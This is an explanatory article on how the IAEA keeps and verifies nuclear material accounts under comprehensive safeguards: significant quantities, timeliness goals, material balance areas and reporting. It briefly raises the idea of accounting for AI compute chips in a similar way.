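# Nuclear Material Accountancy under IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards, and Whether AI Compute Could Be Accounted for in the Same Way

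## The purpose of nuclear material accountancy and who carries it out

Nuclear material accountancy is the practice of keeping measured accounts of uranium, plutonium and thorium so that missing material can be detected. Plant operators keep these accounts anyway, for safety, cost control and protection against theft. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state also reports its accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation whose inspectors check them against the material itself. The aim is to find out in time if a government has taken material from its civil nuclear industry to build a bomb. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has such an agreement. People who want international limits on the most powerful AI systems often cite this arrangement as a model, with specialised computer chips accounted for instead of plutonium.

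### The material and the fuel cycle

A fission bomb needs a chain reaction that runs through a compact lump of metal in about a millionth of a second. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which must split more nuclei before the lump blows apart. Only a few isotopes (variants of an element that differ in their number of neutrons) can sustain this. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons or slows them down without splitting, and only 0.7% uranium-235, which splits readily, so a lump of natural uranium metal will not explode, however large it is. A state that wants a weapon must therefore either enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, or obtain plutonium, which forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, and weapon designers prefer about 90%.

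Thorium is on the list because reactors can breed uranium-233 from it, which provides a third route to a weapon. Neptunium and americium are not on the list, although a weapon is conceivable with either. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agency's Board of Governors, the 35-state body that oversees it, judged the risk from neptunium much lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil as of 1999. The Board settled for monitoring both under a separate, largely voluntary scheme.

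Uranium passes through a chain of plants on its way to and from a reactor. Mills concentrate the ore, and conversion plants purify it and turn it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when gently heated. Centrifuges in an enrichment plant then split the gas into a stream richer in uranium-235 (the product) and a poorer one (the tails). For example, a large power reactor might need 20 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5% uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235, the enrichment plant must take in about 184 tonnes of natural uranium and will produce about 164 tonnes of tails. The uranium-235 must also balance, with 1.31 tonnes going in, 0.90 tonnes leaving in the product and 0.41 tonnes staying in the tails. Accountancy relies on balances like these, which hold because centrifuges and chemical processes move atoms around without destroying them.

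The same example shows why enrichment plants attract so much attention. By the industry's standard measure of separation effort, enriching natural uranium to 4.5% takes nearly four fifths of the work needed to reach 90%. A state with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the work of enriching it to 90%.

Fabrication plants press the enriched uranium into pellets, seal the pellets in metal rods, and bundle the rods into the fuel assemblies that go into the reactor. After a few years the operator removes the assemblies as spent fuel. By then about 1% of the heavy metal is plutonium, so the reactor in the example discharges roughly 200 kg of plutonium a year. That is about 25 times the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, which is the approximate amount from which the making of a bomb cannot be ruled out. The plutonium is hard to extract because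 it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Only a reprocessing plant, which dissolves the fuel behind thick shielding, can separate it.

### What the agreements require

The IAEA's first safeguards covered only part of a country's nuclear activities. Its Statute, in force since 1957, required the agency to ensure that the help it gave was not used for any military purpose, and its first rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. By 1968 the rules covered reactors of every size as well as conversion, fabrication and reprocessing plants. Agreements under these rules are item-specific. They list particular reactors, materials or equipment, typically because the supplier made safeguards a condition of the sale. Such an agreement does not prevent the state from running other reactors without inspection.

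The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, closed that gap for most of the world. Article III.1 requires every party to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, except the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China).

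The template for comprehensive safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under its first paragraph, the state agrees to accept safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controls them. Source material means natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium; special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The second paragraph gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of this material.

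Paragraph 28 sets the objective of safeguards as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Diversion means moving material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the IAEA only has to establish that material is missing and nobody can say where it went, not find a bomb workshop. Paragraph 29 makes material accountancy a measure of "fundamental importance", with containment (walls, vessels, seals) and surveillance (mostly cameras) as complements. Paragraph 30 requires the technical conclusion to state the material unaccounted for, or MUF, for each accounting area over a given period, along with the limits of accuracy of the figures. MUF is the difference between what the books show and what a stocktaking finds.

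The drafters therefore wanted a number with a stated uncertainty, but the public gets an annual sentence about each group of states, such as that declared material "remained in peaceful activities". The confidentiality rule in paragraph 5 keeps the detailed figures between the agency, its Board and the state concerned, so outsiders can't easily judge how well a given plant's accounts balance.

On paper, the IAEA does not have to prove that a state diverted nuclear material. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, which is a much lower standard, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration.

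Even under a comprehensive agreement, the full safeguards procedures do not apply to all nuclear material. They begin only once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, which excludes mines and ore mills. They end when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too dilute to be of use, or not practicably recoverable. Paragraph 14 also lets a state withdraw material for non-explosive military use, which in practice means submarine reactors. The Board considered reports on the naval propulsion plans of Australia and Brazil in 2024.

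The five nuclear-weapon states have another kind of agreement. Each has made a voluntary offer of civil plants and material, from which the IAEA may choose some to inspect. Each state may withdraw material under the terms of its agreement.

| Type of agreement | Who has one | What it covers | What the IAEA looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | NPT states without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Diversion, undeclared production, undeclared material anywhere in the state |
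| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan | Only the listed plants, material and equipment | Diversion or misuse of the listed items |
| Voluntary offer | The five NPT weapon states | Civil plants that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Withdrawal of material outside the agreed terms |

### Why the drafters chose to follow the material

The IAEA's Statute allows inspectors access at all times to all places, data and people connected with a safeguarded project. When an open committee of member states met in 1970 to write the template for NPT safeguards agreements, the industrial countries without nuclear weapons did not want to allow such access to their whole nuclear industry. West Germany and Japan objected most strongly. They were building their own fuel plants and working on breeder reactors, they expected to compete with American and British firms for exports, and they feared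 that inspectors who could move freely through a plant would take its secrets home. They also resented that the five weapon states had no duty to admit inspectors.

The alternative came largely from the nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where a group under the physicist Wolf Häfele worked on what they called safeguarding the flow of material. They reasoned that an inspector who measures everything that enters a plant, everything that leaves and everything in stock does not need to know what happens in between, as long as the measurements agree. West German diplomats got the principle into the preamble of the NPT, and it reappears in paragraph 6 of INFCIRC/153, which calls for instruments and other techniques at "certain strategic points". Routine inspectors may go only to those agreed points and to the records.

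The rest of the template also reflects the commercial worry. Safeguards must avoid "undue interference" in peaceful activities, and the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can insist that the agency study sensitive design drawings on the state's own premises, and it can object to individual inspectors. The committee finished its work in early 1971, and the Board approved the text on 20 April that year. The voluntary offers responded to the complaint about unfairness. According to the IAEA glossary, one of their purposes was to allay fears that safeguards would put the nuclear industries of the other states at a commercial disadvantage.

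The outcome partly weakened safeguards. Inspectors lost the freedom to look around, and a method that follows declared material through declared points is of little use for material that never passes through them. But the industrial states also gave something up. They accepted safeguards on everything, including plants they had designed and built themselves, which no item-specific agreement had required of a whole country. A material balance also gives the two sides a quantity to argue over, rather than an inspector's impression. Whether the trade was good depends on how small the measurement error can be made, and in 1971 nobody had yet tried the method on a large reprocessing plant under IAEA safeguards.

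### Operator, state and agency

Three parties share the work. The operator of each plant weighs, samples and analyses the material and keeps the records. The state runs a national system of accounting and control, usually through its nuclear regulator, which collects the operators' figures and reports them to the IAEA. The IAEA then verifies the reports, including through inspections. The safeguards tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes the same sequence. Some regions also have a body between the state and the IAEA, such as Euratom in the European Union or the joint agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991.

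Under paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153, the national system should include records, stocktaking, estimates of measurement uncertainty, a procedure for comparing the quantities that shippers and receivers report, and a way to evaluate unmeasured losses. The IAEA must make full use of this system and avoid duplicating it, which keeps the agency small.

The state being inspected supplies the accounting data. A thief inside a plant has to fool the operator and the regulator, and a good national system will often catch him. A government that diverts material may have the help of both, and can then falsify the records so that they balance. An audit of the records alone would show only that they are consistent, so paragraph 7 requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations.

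### Counting and measuring

The difficulty of nuclear material accountancy depends mainly on the form of the material. In an item facility, such as a power reactor or a spent fuel store, the material stays in sealed objects with serial numbers. An inspector can count them, check that they are genuine and compare the total with the records. A typical assembly for a pressurised water reactor holds just under half a tonne of uranium and, after use, perhaps 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so a state would have to remove about two used assemblies to get a significant quantity of plutonium.

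Bulk facilities, such as conversion, enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing plants, handle nuclear material as powder, liquid or gas. An operator cannot count a solution of plutonium nitrate, so it has to measure the volume and concentration. Every measurement has some error, and some material always stays in pipes and filters. A reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year separates about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A 1% error on that flow is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing has been stolen.

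Abrupt and protracted diversion call for different checks. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes a significant quantity or more within a short time, such as 8 kg of plutonium over a weekend. In a protracted diversion, it takes the same amount in small portions, such as 155 g a week for a year, which is about 0.1 per cent of the 154 kg that the plant above processes each week. Frequent checks are the defence against abrupt diversion, because a sudden gap of 8 kg is fairly easy to see but the metal could soon be in a weapon. Frequent checks alone do little against protracted diversion, because measurement error hides each week's loss and only a precise account over many months has a chance of showing it.

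### The scale of the system

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, 182 of which had comprehensive agreements, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, Sada El-Balad's Arabic-language report on the agency's safeguards statement for that year. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 sites. The 190 states do not include North Korea, because the IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009. Three NPT parties still have no comprehensive agreement in force.

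The agency drew conclusions for 179 of the 190 states, but some were stronger than others. For 75 states it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 95 it concluded this only for the material that the state had declared. Of these 95, 63 had accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement with wider access and reporting, but the agency was still evaluating them. The other 32 had not accepted it. The agency drew no conclusion for 11 states that keep an old form of small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection rights in countries with little or no nuclear material. The Board called that form a weakness in 2005. In June 2026 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran, published by the IAEA (2026), which notes the Director General's report that the agency can draw no conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared.

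The IAEA supports its visits with a good deal of equipment. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own figures for 2025: more than 24,000 seals verified, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in service, nearly 1,000 samples collected and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images bought. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, as saying that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. They visited about 1,300 sites that year, so the average was fewer than eleven days per site.

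The material under these checks amounts to well over 200,000 significant quantities, most of it plutonium still in spent fuel. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 gives a regular budget of €431.59 million for all the agency's work, including cancer care and crop research. Verification takes somewhat more than a third of that, about €160 million a year. States and operators pay for their own measurement and reporting, including most of the weighing and sampling, so the IAEA's budget covers only part of the cost of keeping the accounts.

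## Setting the target: how much missing material matters and how soon it must be noticed

Inspectors have fewer than eleven days a year for the average site, so they cannot investigate every missing gram, and measurement error will always make some material seem to be missing. The IAEA therefore has to decide beforehand how large a loss it wants to detect and how quickly. INFCIRC/153 gives no number for either. The agency settled on numbers in the second half of the 1970s, with help from a standing group of experts from member states, and publishes them in its safeguards glossary, which has no legal status. In a booklet on safeguards practice, the IAEA (1985) conceded that physics alone could not produce these numbers and that they rested on "technico-political judgement and consensus". Any threshold for AI compute would also rest on judgement and consensus of this kind.

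### The amount: significant quantities

Besides the 8 kg for plutonium, the IAEA has set a significant quantity for each of the other materials. The values in its 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition.

| Material | One significant quantity | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | 8 kg if pure |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 28 kg of uranium at 90%, 42 kg at 60%, 125 kg at 20% |
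| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1.7 t of uranium at 4.5%; 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 t of thorium | 20 t |

The IAEA calls plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium "direct-use" material, because a state could make a weapon from them without enriching them further or irradiating them in a reactor. This includes plutonium in spent fuel, even though a state would have to extract it first. All other nuclear material is "indirect-use". A state that starts from low enriched uranium needs more uranium-235 than one that starts from highly enriched uranium, because further enrichment leaves some of it behind in the tails.

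The IAEA counts plutonium by total weight, whatever its mix of isotopes, so 8 kg from a power reactor is one significant quantity, just as 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium is. The only exemption is for plutonium that is at least 80% plutonium-238, which gives off a lot of heat and is used mostly to power spacecraft.

A significant quantity is an estimate of how much nuclear material a state would have to take from a civil plant to make one weapon. It includes an allowance for losses in processing, but the glossary does not give the size of that allowance. If a state took plutonium nitrate, for example, it would have to turn the solution into metal and then shape the metal, and some of the plutonium would end up as residue and scrap. A significant quantity is different from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A material's critical mass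 varies with its shape, density and purity and with whatever surrounds it.

The uranium values are weights of uranium-235 alone, so dividing them by the enrichment gives the weight of uranium. At 4.5%, the enrichment of ordinary reactor fuel, 75 kg of uranium-235 comes in 75 / 0.045 = 1,667 kg of uranium. Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. At that level, 25 kg of uranium-235 comes in 25 / 0.60 = 41.7 kg of uranium. Enrichment plants store uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which is about two thirds uranium by weight, so this amount would weigh about 62 kg as hexafluoride. Readers of news reports about stockpiles should check whether the weight given is for uranium-235, uranium or uranium hexafluoride.

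One significant quantity of uranium is 377 kg at 19.9% enrichment but only 125 kg at 20%. A state that enriched its stock from 19.9% to 20% would therefore have about three times as many significant quantities, although the material would be barely any closer to a bomb. The 20% line is a convention, but reactor designers specify fuel at 19.75% to stay below it.

### Counting in fuel assemblies

For a reactor or a fuel store, it is more useful to know how many items make up a significant quantity. A typical assembly for a pressurised water reactor contains about 460 kg of uranium. A fresh assembly enriched to 4.5% contains 20.7 kg of uranium-235, so a significant quantity (75 kg of uranium-235) is 3.6 assemblies, or four in practice. Two used assemblies are enough. The table gives rounded figures for other common fuels.

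| Fuel | Metal per item | Fresh items for one significant quantity | Used items for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water reactor assembly | 460 kg | 4 | 2 |
| Boiling water reactor assembly | 180 kg | 10 | 5 |
| Heavy-water reactor bundle (natural uranium) | 19 kg | about 530 | about 110 |
| Pressurised water reactor assembly with 8% plutonium | 460 kg | less than 1 | less than 1 |

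The last row is mixed oxide fuel (MOX), in which plutonium from reprocessing replaces most of the uranium-235. One fresh MOX assembly contains about 37 kg of plutonium, more than four significant quantities, and is not yet radioactive enough to deter theft. Heavy-water reactor fuel is at the other extreme, since a thief would need a truckload of bundles to get one significant quantity. But these reactors refuel while running and handle thousands of bundles a year, so inspectors have far more items to track.

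The reactor from the first section takes in 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, in about 43 assemblies. This fuel contains 900 kg of uranium-235, or 12 significant quantities. When the assemblies are discharged, they contain about 25 significant quantities of plutonium. By amount alone, inspectors should be about twice as concerned about the spent fuel. But a state could not use the plutonium without a reprocessing plant, which the significant quantity does not take into account. The IAEA accounts for this when it sets the deadline for noticing a loss.

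### The deadline: conversion times

Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the finished metal components of a weapon. The timeliness goals in the last column come from the 2001 glossary.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
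| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh MOX or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20%, or thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

Pure compounds are at the lower end of the one-to-three-week range, with mixtures and scrap at the higher end.

These times assume that the state already has all the plants it needs, has rehearsed the process with a substitute metal, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The estimates do not include final assembly or transport to the conversion plant.

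This assumption is very pessimistic for most countries, which have no secret reprocessing plant and no weapon waiting for its core. The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it developed for each type of facility between 1988 and 1995, applied it to every country. The 1985 IAEA booklet compared the approach to airport security, where staff treat every bag as if it might contain something forbidden without suspecting any particular passenger. No government can complain of being singled out, but inspectors spend much of their time in countries that could not use the material quickly.

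The assumption may not be pessimistic enough for low enriched uranium. The estimate of three to twelve months assumes an enrichment plant of a certain size, and a state already running thousands of centrifuges might need less time.

### How the timeliness goals follow

The 2001 IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and says it should roughly equal conversion time. The agency then set goals of one month for unirradiated direct-use material, three months for direct-use material in irradiated fuel, and one year for indirect-use material. Inspectors therefore need to check a store of separated plutonium about twelve times a year, a spent fuel pond four times, and a store of low enriched uranium once.

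The rounding is always towards the longer interval. The goals for spent fuel and low enriched uranium are at the upper end of their conversion ranges, and the goal for plutonium metal is three or four times the conversion time. Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal on the first day of every month, and the state removes 8 kg on the second. If conversion takes ten days, the metal parts are ready on the twelfth, almost three weeks before the next inspection. If the state did not know the inspection dates, the chance of a check within those ten days would be about one in three. Seals and cameras can help, but only if someone checks them in time.

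The booklet describes the timeliness goal as the detection time adapted to the conditions at a plant, and as a goal that "also reflects the available safeguards resources". At the time, the goals ranged from up to four weeks for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium to twelve months for low enriched and natural uranium. Detection can therefore be "timely" even if it comes shortly after a state has finished the metal parts.

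The agency may also accept longer detection times where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, because the country would first have to build the secret plant that the standard estimate assumes it already has. This lengthened the goal for spent fuel from three months to one year in many countries. The reasoning is sound if there is no secret plant, but the IAEA is much less able to check that than to count fuel assemblies in a pond.

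### The inspection goal and how often the IAEA met it

The inspection goal for each facility combines the amount and the deadline. Its quantity component covers both abrupt and protracted diversion. Inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during the material balance period, the time between two stocktakings, which is usually about a year. They must also conclude that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the plant. The timeliness component covers only abrupt diversion. Inspectors must check often enough during the calendar year to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity all at once.

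Only the quantity component covers a slow theft, such as the 155 g a week in the first section. But even a perfect annual stocktaking could reveal an abrupt loss of 8 kg too late, up to a year after it happened.

The IAEA attaches probabilities to these goals. In 1985, it planned its accountancy checks to have a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a loss of the chosen size and a false alarm rate below 5%. The 2001 glossary lists two standard detection probabilities, 90% for "high" and 20% for "low". An inspection at the low level would miss a diversion four times out of five and is useful mostly as a deterrent.

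In item facilities, the agency can easily aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity. In a bulk facility, measurement error may make that impossible, and the IAEA sets its inspection goals with "their attainability in mind". The 1985 booklet claimed that a goal of one significant quantity or less was attainable at most bulk plants of the day. The large reprocessing plant in the first section would be a much harder case. The booklet points out that an inspection plan designed to detect a larger amount can still catch a diversion of 8 kg, but with a lower probability. This is a reasonable way to plan inspections, but it means that a plant can meet its inspection goal while the agency has a poor chance of noticing the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium.

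The goals also apply to each facility separately. A state with five plutonium plants might take 2 kg from each, 10 kg in all, without taking a significant quantity from any one of them. It might also lend material from one plant to another to fill a gap on the day of an inspection. The Safeguards Criteria therefore include some checks that inspectors coordinate across a whole country.

The IAEA had a mixed record of meeting its goals. In 1979 it fully attained 27% of them overall, and 60% of those for material directly usable in weapons. By 1984 the figures were 53% and 71%. At major facilities the rate was 63% in 1986, rose to 81% in 1990 and fell to 69% in 1992. The usual reasons for missing a goal were mundane, such as a broken camera, a delayed sample or a shortage of inspectors, and a later stocktaking typically showed that no material was missing. Full attainment means that inspectors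 satisfied all the relevant Criteria and resolved in time every anomaly involving a significant quantity or more. The percentages therefore measure how much of its planned work the agency completed, and give little indication of how likely it was to catch a real diversion.

### What the IAEA applies now

The significant quantities and conversion times are still in use, but the status of the timeliness goals is less clear. The 2001 IAEA glossary has an entry listing them. The section on safeguards concepts in the 2022 edition has no such entry, and it describes detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon.

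The agency made the change because it now prefers to plan for each country as a whole, a method called the state-level approach. Its analysts work out the routes by which a particular country could get material for a weapon, then set a performance target for each step. The glossary's example is a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. By the end of 2018 the agency had such plans for about 130 countries, which held nearly all the nuclear material under comprehensive agreements.

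Where no such plan exists, the IAEA still works mainly from the Safeguards Criteria, and conversion times still determine how quickly it must detect a diversion, presumably with the old goals of one month, three months and one year. Many of the plans may use the same intervals, but nobody outside the agency and the country concerned can tell, because the plans are internal documents and the glossary gives no target values.

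This lets the IAEA spend less time on a country with one research reactor and more on a country with centrifuges. But the old goals were public, so anyone could compare the interval between inspections at a spent fuel pond with the published figure of three months. Outsiders can no longer do that for most countries.

### Are the quantities too large?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, published the best-known criticism of the significant quantities in 1995, in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that a state with even modest technical skill would need much less material than the IAEA assumed, and that the agency should cut its values to about an eighth, or 1 kg for plutonium and about 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

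The IAEA's recommendations on protecting material against theft give the critics some support. Their strictest category begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which are a quarter and a fifth of the respective significant quantities. The comparison is imperfect, because guards can protect 2 kg as easily as 8 kg and it makes sense to stop a thief long before he has enough for a weapon. An accountant has to distinguish the missing amount from errors in the books, which is harder when the amount is small.

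Some specialists think the values are too strict in other cases. For instance, plutonium with a large share of plutonium-238 is much less attractive for weapons, but it counts in full until the share reaches 80%.

Defenders of the present values reply that the experts who recommended them had in mind a state making its first weapon, which would be less skilful and waste more material than an established weapon state. They also point out that governments accepted the values. In June 1990 a British energy minister, Tony Baldry, told Parliament that the IAEA's member states, including the United Kingdom, accepted the definition in the glossary (Hansard, 1990). His statement is evidence of consent, but he gave no technical argument for the numbers. The defenders' strongest reply is probably that a significant quantity is a planning figure, and inspectors who aim to detect a loss of 8 kg still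 have some chance of finding a loss of 4 kg.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the definition. If the significant quantity is the amount from which a bomb "cannot be excluded", it should be near the lower end of what a competent state would need, and allowing for material wasted in a clumsy first attempt makes it larger. Most replies defend the number as a workable target, which is a different claim. The agency could reasonably keep 8 kg for planning but stop suggesting that smaller amounts are safe.

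How much a cut would help depends on the plant. At the large reprocessing plant, 1 kg is about 0.01% of the annual throughput, far less than an annual balance could detect, so a lower value would only make the plant miss its target by more. In a spent fuel pond, inspectors would have to notice one missing assembly instead of two, which is more work but feasible. The biggest change would come at small sites. A research reactor with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched fuel holds a fifth of a significant quantity today, and would hold more than one and a half if the value were cut to 3 kg. A state with several such sites could collect enough for a weapon without any of them holding a significant quantity under the present rules. The IAEA put the thresholds on its list for review in the mid-1990s, during the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, but left them unchanged.

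## Dividing facilities into accounting areas and keeping the books

Inspectors can notice that 8 kg of plutonium is missing only if they know how much should be there. A single figure for a whole country would combine the measurement errors of every plant and would not show where a loss had occurred. The IAEA and the state therefore divide nuclear facilities into accounting areas, and the operator keeps separate books for each one.

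### Areas and measurement points

A material balance area (MBA) can be a whole plant, part of a plant or a group of small sites. Under paragraph 110 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template agreement, the operator must be able to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of the area and, when necessary, how much is inside it.

Key measurement points are places where nuclear material is in a form that can be measured. Some are for flows in and out, and others are for stock. According to an IAEA reporting guide (2016), a power reactor is typically one material balance area (MBA) with three stock points (the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pond) and three flow points (the arrival of fresh fuel, its discharge from the core, and the departure of spent fuel).

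The state reports what crosses the boundary of a material balance area (MBA) and what the operator finds there at a stocktaking, but not movements inside it. Operators often keep their own sub-accounts, for example for the reactor core and the spent fuel pond, because these make it much easier to find where material went missing.

The IAEA draws the boundaries of the accounting areas from a questionnaire in which the operator describes the plant, and records them in a document called a facility attachment. It now asks for the questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, when adding a weighing station is far cheaper than it would be in a finished plant.

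### How large an area should be

Paragraph 46(b) of INFCIRC/153 gives four criteria for drawing the boundaries of accounting areas. One is that an area's size should depend on how accurately the operator can draw up its balance. In practice this means weighing the advantages of small areas against their disadvantages.

Small areas help mainly because measurement error grows with the amount of material. If the large reprocessing plant consisted of two parallel lines with separate accounts, its error of 80 kg of plutonium a year would become 40 kg for each line, so a loss from either line would be easier to detect. Dividing a single line into consecutive stages would not reduce the error in this way, because all the plutonium would still pass through every stage. It would only show which stage the loss occurred in.

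On the other hand, every new boundary needs instruments, staff and paperwork, and inspectors have to check it. Material partway through a process may also be in a form that nobody can measure well. If the operator overstates a transfer between two small areas by 5 kg, one area will seem to have 5 kg too much and the other 5 kg too little, whereas the mistake would not appear in a single account covering both. Inspectors also learn more about the process from small areas, which worried West Germany and Japan in 1970.

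The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) suggests dividing a plant that makes fuel into three accounting areas: a feed store, a process area and a product store. The two stores hold large amounts of uranium, mostly in containers or finished assemblies that staff can count. Powder, pellets and scrap are all in the process area, so the difference between the books and the stock there reflects the quality of the plant's measurements, separately from the contents of the stores.

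The second criterion is to take advantage of containment and surveillance. If a storeroom has thick walls, one door and a camera, the operator only needs to measure what passes through the door, and the camera helps show that nothing left another way.

The IAEA may also merge several areas, even on different sites, if it can still verify the result. It does this mostly for universities, hospitals and other small users that each have no more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. In this unit, material closer to weapons use counts for more. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram, while for uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One area can cover all the small users in a country, provided the stock list shows where each batch is.

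The last criterion protects trade secrets. A state can ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive process step, such as a hall of centrifuges, so that the accounts cover what goes in and out but not what happens inside. This works well for declared material, but the accounts would still balance if an operator secretly fed undeclared uranium into the hall and removed the product.

### Where the account begins and ends

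Under paragraph 34(c), full accounting starts when material pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. Yellowcake, the concentrate that mills make from ore, is usually not pure enough. The state only has to tell the IAEA when it imports yellowcake or exports it to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the purpose is non-nuclear.

This leaves a gap for countries that mine their own uranium. The reactor in the first section needs 184 tonnes of natural uranium a year. If a state diverted 10 tonnes of this, or about 5%, between the mill and the conversion plant, it would have a significant quantity, and its accounts would show no loss because the material had never been in them. The Additional Protocol narrows the gap. It requires states to declare where their mines and mills are, what they can produce, what they produced in the past year,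 and any site that holds more than 10 tonnes of uranium in this early form. But states don't have to keep detailed accounts of this material, so inspectors have no balance to check. Some governments track yellowcake in their national systems anyway.

When nuclear material is used up, too dilute or irrecoverable, the operator can remove it from the books only after the state applies and the IAEA agrees. Thorium in magnesium alloys and uranium in coloured glass can qualify for removal. Nuclear waste can qualify only after the operator has fixed it in a material such as glass, concrete or bitumen.

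Waste that does not qualify may be classed as retained waste. It no longer counts towards the area's inventory but remains under safeguards, so the operator needs a separate record of it. Spent fuel stays in the main account indefinitely because a reprocessing plant could recover its plutonium.

States can also ask the IAEA to exempt limited amounts of nuclear material from safeguards. The ceilings are 1 kg for plutonium and enriched uranium together (with the uranium weighted by its enrichment), 10 tonnes for natural uranium, 20 tonnes for the most depleted uranium and 20 tonnes for thorium. Each of the last three equals one significant quantity, so a state could have three significant quantities exempt at once, although all of that material would need extensive processing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

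### Batches, ledgers and reports

The books record material in batches. A batch is a portion of material, such as a single fuel assembly or twenty drums of the same powder, that the operator handles as a unit and describes with one set of measurements or specifications. Each batch has a name, a description of its physical and chemical form, and a weight, in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium and in kilograms for natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. For enriched uranium, the operator also records the grams of uranium-235.

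Each type of material in an area has its own account in the general ledger, which lists every change and the resulting balance. The current balance, called the book inventory, is the amount that should be present. Operating records, such as those from calibrating tanks and scales, let an inspector trace a ledger figure back to the original measurement. The state must ensure that operators keep the ledger and operating records for at least five years.

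The operator's records feed three regular reports, which the state sends to the IAEA for each area.

| Report | What it contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory change report | Every batch that entered, left or changed | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or was established |
| Physical inventory listing | Every batch present at the stocktaking | Sent with the material balance report |
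| Material balance report | Opening stock, increases, decreases, closing book figure, closing stock and the difference between the last two (MUF) | 30 days after the stocktaking |

Twice a year the IAEA sends the state a statement of each area's book inventory according to the IAEA's database, which the state can compare with its own records.

The reporting deadlines are much too long to give warning of an abrupt diversion. If an operator ships plutonium oxide on 1 July, the report is not due until 30 August, 60 days later, while the IAEA assumes that a state could turn the oxide into weapon parts in one to three weeks. States must send a special report sooner, within 72 hours under current guidance, if they think material may have been lost, but a government that took the material itself would not send one. Only inspections can detect a diversion in time, and inspectors use the reports to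 know what they should find.

### From the enrichment plant to the fuel plant

Suppose an enrichment plant in country A sells a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride to a fuel plant in country B. The standard cylinder for this trade, the 30B, holds up to 2,277 kg of hexafluoride, or about 1,540 kg of uranium. This one contains 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 4.5%, which includes 67.5 kg of uranium-235, or nine tenths of a significant quantity.

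The cylinder contains 1,500 × 0.045² = 3.0 effective kilograms. Countries must notify the IAEA in advance of any export or import of more than one effective kilogram. Country A normally does so at least two weeks before the plant prepares the cylinder for shipping, and country B must do so by the date on which it takes over responsibility. Inspectors can then check and seal the cylinder before it leaves, or be there when the fuel plant unpacks it, but they may not delay it. The two countries agree on when responsibility passes from A to B, which can be no later than the cylinder's arrival. Countries that it only passes through have no responsibility for it.

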